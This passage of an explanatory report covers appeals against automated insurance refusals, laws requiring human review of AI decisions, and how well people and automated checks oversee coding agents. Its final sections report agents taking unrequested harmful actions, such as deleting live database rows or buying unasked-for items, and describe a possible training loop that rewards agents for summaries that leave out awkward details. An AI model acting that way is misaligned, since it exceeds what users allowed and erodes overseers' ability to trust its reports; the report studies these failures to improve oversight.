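| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Medicare Advantage, inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Medicare Advantage, long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Traditional Medicare, run by the government, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 2% |

Most people who appeal a refusal of nursing facility care reach someone with the authority to reverse it, and they get the care. The main failure is that 82% of those refused never appeal. Even a successful appeal takes time that a patient may not have. An initial refusal delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average, and many patients pay part of the bill for each extra day in hospital.

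Some people wait much longer. Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, describe Frances Walter, whose insurer stopped paying for her rehabilitation while she was in severe pain and could not dress herself. A federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars. The ruling took more than a year, and in the meantime she had to spend her life savings and go on Medicaid.

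### What the success rate can and cannot show

The 80.7% success rate covers only refusals that were appealed, and the people who appeal are not a random sample of those refused. Someone with a strong case and a persistent doctor is more likely to appeal, which would push the success rate above the share of all refusals that were wrong. But the sickest patients may be the ones with the strongest cases and too little energy to appeal, which would push the success rate down.

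If every refusal overturned on appeal was wrong and every refusal the insurer upheld was right, then between 9% and 98% of the 4.1 million refusals were wrong. The lower figure assumes that all the refusals nobody appealed were right, and the higher figure assumes that they were all wrong. The appeals data alone cannot narrow this range.

The share of refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024. If only people with the best cases had appealed in 2019, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the success rate should have dropped, but it stayed above 80% every year. This suggests that many people who still don't appeal would probably win, although the mix of treatments may also have changed.

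A low appeal rate doesn't always come with a high success rate. In traditional Medicare, few people appeal and most of them lose. Among the private insurers, Kaiser's patients appealed only 1.6% of refusals and had the lowest success rate, 51.0%, so some first decisions do seem to be better than others.

An overturned refusal was not always a mistake, since the doctor may have left out a document and supplied it with the appeal. Insurers also have a reason to concede appeals. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's official quality rating. KFF suggests that an insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to concede those it gets.

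A very high success rate on appeal is a warning sign about the original decisions. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published in June 2026, reports that insurers reversed 97% of the appealed nursing-facility refusals issued by naviHealth, a contractor that handled half of all such requests. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that UnitedHealth, which owns naviHealth, reversed 99.7% of its own appealed refusals.

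Finding the true error rate requires re-examining decisions that nobody appealed, and Michigan's review is a rare example. The state auditor had found that 92% of MiDAS appeals overturned the fraud finding. The later review reversed 70% of the findings that people had not appealed. Appellants had somewhat better cases, or could at least present more facts at a hearing, but most people who did not appeal had also been wrongly accused. An insurer could estimate the error rate of its refusals by re-examining a random sample of a few hundred.

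### The lawsuits over algorithm-assisted denials

The appeals figures don't show which refusals involved AI, but lawyers for patients are trying to establish that in court. In November 2023, the family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who had broken his leg and ankle, sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, naviHealth's algorithm. It estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of Lokken's rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

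The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care, although its insurance documents had promised that "physicians" and "clinical services staff" would make those decisions. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and that patients won about 90% of appeals. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, traces the widely repeated claim that the AI has a "90% error rate" to this allegation. Potter is a critic of the industry, but he nonetheless points out that the figure covers only refusals that patients challenged. Even if it is correct, it is little evidence about the other 99.8% of patients.

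UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. The judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith proceed. In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company, in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026), to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether it was designed to replace doctors' decisions, but not its source code. Getting this far with the second of the six steps, learning the reasons, took a federal lawsuit and more than two years.

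The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask that the case cover all affected patients, and set December 2027 as the date to be ready for trial. Those dates may move, because in September 2026 the court extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose changes to the others. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar suit. Plaintiffs in a separate case allege that software let doctors at the insurer Cigna refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. Under a *Minute Order* (2026) issued for Judge Dale Drozd, arguments about whether that case can proceed as a class action are scheduled to run until February 2027.

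UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was introducing several kinds of automation. These figures come from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which obtained company documents. The report doesn't show that automation caused the rise. When one model increased refusals in a test, the company said the model had found evidence for refusal that earlier reviewers had missed.

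In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to predict which refusals patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. Its stated goal was to avoid appeals by making the correct decision early. That would be sensible if the insurer rechecked every doubtful refusal. But an insurer could use the same predictions to concede only to patients likely to appeal. Appeals would then become rarer and less successful, which would look like an improvement, while other patients' wrong refusals would stand. The documents don't show that UnitedHealthcare did this.

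### When reversal is quick

Decisions are much easier to reverse when the organisation has kept everything it needs to restore the earlier situation. In spring 2020, the pandemic left YouTube with fewer moderators at work, so it let software remove more videos without human review. It expected more mistakes and assigned extra staff to appeals. According to its transparency data, YouTube removed about 11.4 million videos from April to June, roughly twice as many as in the previous quarter. Uploaders appealed about 325,000 removals, and YouTube restored about 160,000 videos. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about a quarter to about half, which is consistent with the software making more mistakes.

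YouTube could easily correct these mistakes. It notified uploaders and let them appeal, the person handling the appeal could restore the video, and the file was still on YouTube's servers. No court had to establish who owed what. However, uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals, a smaller share than in American health insurance. Many had posted spam or had other good reasons not to appeal, so the unappealed removals were probably right more often than the appealed ones, but the data can't show how often. A restored video may also have missed its audience, for instance if it was about an election that had already taken place.

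### When a right to contest corrects errors, and what it costs

A legal right to contest a decision does little for someone who doesn't know the basis for it. A useful notice would have told the woman in the Michigan example which wages the agency had counted, for which weeks, and that it had averaged them. She would also have needed an appeal deadline that started when she received the notice, and a pause in collection until someone decided her appeal.

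The person who hears an appeal needs to be free to reject the rule as well as the calculation. Dutch judges long failed to reject the rule. Outside review may also improve an organisation's own handling of appeals. HHS OIG has suggested that Medicare Advantage insurers are more careful with appeals because every refusal they uphold automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Medicaid plans and marketplace insurers have no automatic outside review, and they overturn fewer refusals. The three groups differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

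When an appeal succeeds, the organisation should also look for other people with the same problem. If Michigan's agency had traced a few early reversals to averaged wages, it could have searched its files for every other finding based on an average, without waiting for thousands of people to appeal. The Robodebt Royal Commission similarly recommended a system for identifying tribunal cases that raise important legal questions and bringing them to the department's attention. It also recommended publishing welfare rulings.

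Failing to do this is expensive. Australia budgeted about A$30 million for the Royal Commission, on top of the settlements. Michigan had to re-examine more than 60,000 cases. Bridge Michigan reports that the state later awarded a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS, though it would presumably have needed a new system eventually.

A working appeals desk is cheap by comparison, because staff handle only the decisions that people dispute. Suppose the invented insurer's AI makes 2,000 errors in 100,000 claims, all of them wrongful refusals, and 12% of the wronged customers appeal, along with 60 customers whose claims the insurer rightly refused. That makes 300 appeals. If each takes a claims handler two hours at €32 an hour, it costs €64, and the total is €19,200. If the insurer decides every appeal correctly, it fixes 240 errors at €80 each, while reviewers who read every claim and catch half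 of the errors cost €800 per error fixed. But the 1,760 wronged customers who didn't appeal still don't have their money.

Clearer letters and a simpler form would bring in more appeals, including more hopeless ones. If half of the wronged customers appealed, along with 1,000 who had not been wronged, the insurer would handle 2,000 appeals for €128,000. It would fix 1,000 errors, as many as the reviewers would, for less than a sixth of the cost. Part of the saving comes from moving work to the customers. If each spends two hours on an appeal, they put in 4,000 unpaid hours, as many as the insurer's staff.

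## What does the law require?

An EU insurer that wants software to refuse claims without human review must consider how seriously a refusal would affect the customer and what the customer could do about it afterwards. Laws on automated decisions require human involvement at one of three points. Some require a person to make the decision, others require a person who can override or stop the system while it runs, and a third group lets the system decide but requires a person to review the decision if someone objects. Britain recently moved most automated decisions into the third group, and the EU is debating a smaller step in that direction.

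### A person must decide first

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are recruitment without any human involvement and the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

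An organisation may automate the decision in three cases: if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. So even the EU's strictest general rule sometimes allows reversal instead of prior review. Germany has used the exception for national law to let insurers settle a claim automatically if they give the customer what she asked for. That suits the pet claims that Allianz pays by software, but it doesn't help an insurer that wants to automate refusals.

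Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a person is genuinely involved in the decision, the article does not apply, and neither do its rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. This gives organisations an incentive to escape the article by adding a reviewer, and the cheapest reviewer is one who approves everything. European data protection authorities responded early with guidance that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers the relevant data.

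Courts have since looked closely at what the human contributes. SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts, argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't invoke it.

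The Amsterdam courts applied a similar test to Uber, which had deactivated the accounts of drivers it accused of fraud. Uber said that staff in Kraków had examined the cases. The district court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the appeal court found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what its staff contributed. In a parallel case, the district court found that the ride-hailing company Ola had used software to deduct money from drivers' earnings for trips it judged invalid, with no human involved.

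These rulings leave a practical difficulty, because agreement rates alone can't show whether a reviewer is properly checking the AI's decisions. A reviewer who agrees with an AI in 99% of cases may be rubber-stamping its output, or she may be carefully checking an AI that is right 99% of the time. An organisation would have a better defence if it could produce records of what its reviewers examined, or a test on old cases showing that they catch errors.

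A newer EU law, the Platform Work Directive, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or terminate the account of a platform worker such as an Uber driver. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to implement it. The worker can also request a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, compensate the worker.

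Several American states have adopted a similar rule for health insurance. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional to refuse coverage as medically unnecessary. Texas bars automated systems from making such refusals, even in part, and an Arizona law requires a medical director to review each one individually and use independent judgement. Insurers may generally still automate approvals. The cost rule for review supports using reviewers' time this way, because a wrongful refusal usually does more harm than a wrongful approval.

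Requiring a doctor to make the decision doesn't guarantee that she reads the file. The plaintiffs in the Cigna case allege that doctors there signed about one refusal a second, which could satisfy a law that specifies only who must decide. Arizona's wording about individual review is harder to satisfy that way. These state laws generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage plans, which follow federal rules. Those rules require a physician or other appropriate health professional to review a refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it.

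### A person must be able to override or stop the system

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" AI systems, is mainly a rule about design. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

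Under the article, the overseer must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. She must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

None of this requires anyone to review each decision before it takes effect. A human on the loop can satisfy Article 14 if the oversight matches the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The power to "reverse" applies only to the system's output. An official can use it to change a refusal to an approval, but Article 14 doesn't make her employer repay the money a family lost in the meantime.

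Remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a station camera with a list of wanted people, is an exception. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each person rejects half of the false matches, and they judge independently, together they stop 75% of them. If each also wrongly rejects 5% of true matches, together they reject nearly 10% of those. In practice the second check probably stops fewer additional false matches, because both people see the same photograph and the same suggestion from the software. Lawmakers may waive the requirement where they consider it disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are the most likely users of the software.

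Article 26 sets duties for the organisation that uses a high-risk system, which the act calls the deployer. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Six months would have been far too short in Michigan, where the agency was still correcting fraud findings up to four years later.

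Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the AI's role and of the decision's main elements. It covers most uses listed in Annex III of the act, including hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits. The decision must significantly affect the person, and they must think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 applies even if a human made the final decision. The GDPR already provides something similar for fully automated decisions. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an explanation of how her data had been used, and that sending her a complex formula was not enough.

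Annex III of the EU AI Act leaves out some decisions that matter to customers. It lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not claims for spoiled food or a dog's operation. An insurer that automates those claims would have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR if a refusal is significant enough, but would have no duty under Article 14 of the AI Act.

### When the AI Act's oversight rules apply

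The oversight rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) cites the lack of technical standards as one reason for the delay.

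An exemption for older systems may matter as much as the delay. Orrick explains that an Annex III system on the market before December 2027 comes under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay exempt for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them, so a benefits office will eventually need effective oversight of an old system, while a private employer may not.

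It is less clear when people can use the right to an explanation. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering the first three sections of the act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 14 and 26 but not Article 86. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, so the right to an explanation appears to apply already. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are also postponed, so an employer could argue that no system yet triggers the right.

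### The law accepts a second look afterwards

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has now largely reversed its default. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026, an organisation may generally make significant decisions by machine alone. It must tell people about those decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The act defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that phrase covers.

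The California privacy regulator's rules on automated decision technology cover significant decisions about loans, housing, education, employment and health care. Businesses already using the technology must comply from 1 January 2027. A business must let consumers opt out of its use for such a decision, unless it lets them appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the result. Narrower exceptions apply to some hiring and work-allocation decisions.

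A business can avoid the rules altogether if a person is sufficiently involved. That person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These conditions resemble those the EDPS set for effective oversight. Green wanted evidence that the reviewer catches errors, which these conditions don't require.

Colorado passed the first broad American state law on high-risk AI in 2024. It would have allowed people to appeal harmful decisions, with human review where technically feasible. Lawmakers postponed its start from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law on automated decision technology that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law also gives people a qualified right to have a human reconsider an adverse decision.

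| Law | Before the decision takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person decides, unless an exception applies | Human intervention and a right to contest, under the contract and consent exceptions |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Someone can override or stop the system; two people confirm a biometric match | An explanation on request |
| EU Platform Work Directive | A person decides on suspension or termination | Review, then correction or compensation |
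| UK act of 2025 | No person needed, unless the decision uses sensitive data | Human intervention and a right to contest |
| California privacy rules | Consumers can opt out, unless the business offers an appeal | Appeal to a person who can overturn the decision |
| California health insurance law | A health professional makes any refusal on medical grounds | The ordinary insurance appeals |

The British and Californian approach costs organisations much less than prior review, but it depends on people disputing decisions, and patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024. Neither law requires an organisation that loses an appeal to search for other customers with the same problem. A company could therefore follow the rules and correct every reported error, yet leave most of its errors in place.

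### The dispute over Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that is separate from the one on AI and is not yet law. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that organisations may make them under the three existing exceptions. It would also widen the contract exception, so that automation could count as necessary even if a human could have made the same decision.

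The second change would probably matter more in practice. Data protection law sets a high bar for "necessary", and authorities have read the exception narrowly. A bank whose clerks can assess loans has trouble showing that it needs software to assess them alone. Under the proposal, the clerks' ability would no longer count against the bank. A refused applicant could still ask for human intervention, so for contracts the safeguard would come after the decision instead of before it.

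EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, objects that the Commission would abandon a prohibition with limited exceptions. Replacing "forbidden unless" with "allowed only if" could weaken protection, even if the two wordings appear to permit the same decisions. Courts usually read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and the prohibition lets the Court of Justice protect people who have never heard of Article 22.

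Member states initially seemed to agree with the critics. The first draft from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, dropped the change in February 2026, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this. In April the Council brought back a weaker version. The new draft, explained in the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the prohibition and the three exceptions as they are and moves the point about contracts to a recital, an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law that guides judges but does not bind them as the articles do. The recital remained in the Council's June text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), and states that a firm may automate a contract decision that a human could also make.

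Governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Talks between governments and Parliament can begin only after Parliament votes, so the current Article 22 will remain in force for some time. The final wording is still undecided, and most of the public debate has been about cookies, AI training and the definition of personal data.

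Business groups want the clearer rule and dislike the Council's compromise. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv calls the Council's approach a step in entirely the wrong direction. Barczentewicz (2026) complains in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the Council is cutting the binding text, lengthening the recitals and leaving more to regulators whose strict readings caused the trouble. Article 22 is an example, because a bank that relied on the recital would still have to wait for a regulator or a court to confirm that its lending software was "necessary".

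Industry also has a good argument that its critics seldom address. If the law forbids full automation but accepts a human signature, some firms will pay people just to sign off on the AI's decisions. The customer then waits longer, gets no real review, and loses the right to contest the decision, which she would have had under the contract exception. A rule that allowed automation and guaranteed a good appeal process might serve her better.

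The critics' best reply is that a prohibition makes the organisation justify automating the decision, whereas a law that relies on appeals leaves the person affected to discover the error and fight it, often with little information. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page of reports by the German news site netzpolitik.org, includes a November 2026 article by Muna Turki on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the package would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers had used the GDPR's right of access to their data to defend their rights at work, and the Commission wanted to let organisations refuse access requests that abuse this right for purposes other than data protection. Loosening Article 22 and restricting access at the same time would make people more dependent on appeals while leaving them less information to support an appeal.

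The data protection authorities have concentrated on the definition of personal data, but the standard they apply is relevant here too. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, wants changes that "actually clarify obligations" while keeping a high level of protection. The contract recital clarifies one point, but it doesn't explain what "necessary" still means once a human alternative no longer matters, so it may only move the litigation to a different question.

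Neither side has shown how much money is at stake. The technologist Robin Berjon cites a Commission evaluation that estimates the administrative savings from all its simplification packages, not just the digital one, at under €12 billion a year, or about 0.07% of EU GDP. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, he argues that this can't justify substantial changes to a law protecting fundamental rights, and that new legal uncertainty would hurt small firms most. The figure isn't specific to Article 22, and it may leave out the reviewers' wages a bank could save. The EU's older estimate of about €7,800 for overseeing one AI system doesn't measure these savings either, because it concerned the AI Act.

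### How the rules apply to AI agents

All these laws depend on being able to identify a decision. An AI agent handling an insurance claim may take two hundred actions, such as opening files, querying a weather database, labelling the claim suspicious and drafting a letter. Article 22 applies to a refusal of the claim, but it doesn't require a person to approve each action, because almost none of them has a legal or similarly significant effect on the customer.

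The SCHUFA ruling suggests that an employee's signature on a refusal may not be enough to make it a human decision. If the agent labels a claim as probable fraud at step 40, and the employee who signs the letter at step 200 nearly always follows the label, a court could treat the label as the real decision. No court appears to have settled this for agents, but the reasoning applies easily to them. An insurer would be safer if its employee could see the evidence behind the label and change the label before signing.

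Article 22 is harder to apply when harm builds up gradually. Suppose an AI agent managing a warehouse gives one worker slightly worse shifts each week, sends her automatic warnings and moves her down the list for overtime. Each action may be too small to count as a significant decision, yet after six months she has lost a large part of her income. A lawyer could argue that the actions form one decision, but the worker would first have to notice the pattern.

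The AI Act has no separate category for agents. Its duties depend on a system's intended purpose, so a general-purpose agent doesn't become high-risk merely because it can act by itself. But if an employer uses such an agent to screen job applicants, the employer may take on the legal duties of a provider, including the duty to make oversight possible. Few employers can add a reliable stop function to another company's software. Orrick notes that the 2026 amendments also made the EU's AI Office the only supervisor of systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company develops both. This would cover many of the agents that AI laboratories build on their own models and sell.

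Article 14's requirement that a system halt in a "safe state" is harder to meet with an agent than with a machine tool. A saw is safe once the blade stops, but an agent stopped halfway through a batch of payments may have debited accounts without recording why. The act doesn't specify what would count as a safe state in that case.

Official guidance on agents began to appear in 2026, though so far it is mostly general. In January, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office published a report on agentic AI stating that organisations remain responsible for data protection when they use agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued a voluntary governance framework for agents the same month. It recommends limiting what an agent can do, requiring a person's approval at chosen checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regularly checking whether the human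 oversight works.

Checkpoints would reduce two hundred actions to a few decisions that existing law can handle. But checkpoints alone don't satisfy Article 22, because they can come too late. If the agent asks an employee only whether to send the refusal letter, and she can't reopen the fraud label from step 40, she has no real influence over the outcome.

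## What happens to human approval when AI agents act on their own?

Many AI agents that write software ask the user for approval before they run a command that could change something, so in principle a human reviews each of these commands in advance. But nearly all the requests are harmless, users approve nearly all of them, and their attention declines, which engineers call approval fatigue. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both began to let a second AI answer most of these requests in the user's place.

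### Why asking about every action stops working

The number of approval requests grows with the amount of work an agent does on one instruction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Each instruction set off about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Subject experts, who are best able to judge an agent's actions, set off about 12 per instruction and novices about 5, so the experts have more actions to review.

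Approving an agent's actions one by one takes time. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people supervise a simulated assistant. Those who had to approve every action spent about 8 seconds on each. At that pace, 200 approvals take about 26 minutes. The waiting is probably worse, because the agent does nothing until the user notices the request. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee said that having to click every 10 seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

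Approval requests are also hard to judge because they usually show a command but not its effects. A request to run a script may look routine, but it doesn't show what the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had told the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative (a few cases had both problems).

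Users may need to know what the agent did earlier to judge even a clear approval request. Deleting a folder at step 140 is harmless if the agent copied it at step 12, but if the copy failed, the files are lost. The user would have to remember step 12, or go back and look for it, while the agent waits.

She also has her own work to finish. Allianz pays its claims employees to check claims, but a programmer who uses an agent wants a working program by the end of the day, and every refusal delays it. Her employer has in effect made her responsible for overseeing the agent, usually without giving her time to do it.

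### How oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that human oversight of agents gets worse with use because "oversight degrades the overseer". To supervise an agent well, a person needs attention, current knowledge of what the agent is doing, and enough skill in the task to recognise a mistake. Long use of agents erodes all three, as users do less of the work themselves, watch text go by faster than they can read it, and get used to approving. Bainbridge made a similar point about industrial control rooms in 1983, but an agent's user has to make far more decisions per hour than most plant operators did.

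Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that Bainbridge did not have to consider. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on users' reactions, including approvals, and a tired user approves whatever reads smoothly. If developers count that approval as a success, training may favour agents that write confident summaries and leave out awkward details, which makes the next user's review worse. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop and cite no measurement of it in an agent on the market. The evidence on lost skill is also less settled than they suggest, since the colonoscopy studies conflict.

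Their remedies fall into six groups. Some would apply to any reviewer: breaks and rotation, regular practice without AI, training in the errors to expect, and jobs that reward careful checking instead of volume. Others concern the agent's design. The agent could ask for approval only where a decision needs human judgement, and present related changes together so that the user can assess them as a whole. Before an important step, it could deliberately slow her down, for instance by asking her to record her own view first or to name the assumption her approval depends on. The sixth is monitoring the overseer. An employer could plant known errors, or watch for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same.

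Several of these remedies would be unpopular. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. They also recommend that whoever oversees an agent should not benefit from having its output approved. A programmer who uses a coding agent would therefore need a second person to oversee it, and that person's wages would use up much of the money the agent saves.

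Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They think better tools are necessary but not enough, because reading an explanation takes the same attention that the user has run out of. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, which supports this view, 42% of respondents sometimes skipped or cut short their reading of an agent's reasoning because they lacked time, were tired or had too much information to take in.

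The last objection is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances this would require. They also doubt that training on users' preferences can produce such AI, since users tend to prefer fluent and agreeable output even when it makes them less critical.

### What Claude Code's users approve

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user before running commands or editing files. Anthropic then made auto mode the default for individual and team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. In this mode, harmless actions such as reading a file go ahead, and a separate AI model checks riskier ones against the user's instructions and a list of prohibited kinds of action. If the check blocks an action,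 the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user must approve actions by hand again.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the company's reasons for the change. Users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them.

Like any agreement rate, the 97% doesn't by itself measure how carefully users checked. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which approved about 99% of the requests it received. The 39% shows that users do push back when the question interests them. But they may reject a plan just because they want a different feature, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes either.

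Users started a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Without an automated check, many people would in practice have had no check at all.

To measure the catch rate directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic reports the totals and the two kinds of disagreement, and the remaining numbers were calculated from these by subtraction.

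| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring every command to pass both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands instead of the 937 stopped by the check alone, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The gain would have been very small because the testers refused only 5% of the commands the check let through, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

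Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The check's rate stayed flat.

A decline like this can make more oversight less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a filter that sends a person five actions a day and one that sends five hundred, and finds that the second can lead to a worse outcome. For a rough calculation using Anthropic's figures, suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a session, and a dangerous one is equally likely to come at any point. If the user catches 17% of the dangerous ones among the first 50 requests and 5% after that, she catches 8% overall. If a filter showed her only 20 requests, she would catch 17% of the dangerous ones among them. Even if the filter missed half of all the dangerous requests, she would still catch 8.5% of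 the total, slightly more than without it.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic's testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose by approving a command that wiped a stranger's test files. A programmer presumably looks harder at a command aimed at her company's database. The fall from 17% to 5% may also have happened partly because the testers who got through 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest.

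In an independent experiment, Yan asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who approved each action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven actions.

The conditions were much easier because participants saw only 18 requests, written in plain language that named the recipient or the amount, and more than a third of the requests deserved a refusal. Two fifths of the unrequested actions still went ahead, though some of the seven were hardly dangerous. One was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people in this group approved. The gap between 13.6% and 59.6% suggests that a person's catch rate depends heavily on how many requests she gets and how clearly they describe the action.

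Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using an AI model to grade the harm. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check.

These sessions were not randomly assigned, and users have good reason to choose manual approval for dangerous work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer who turns off the automated check and verifies each action himself when working on live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual approval prevents more of them than the automated check does.

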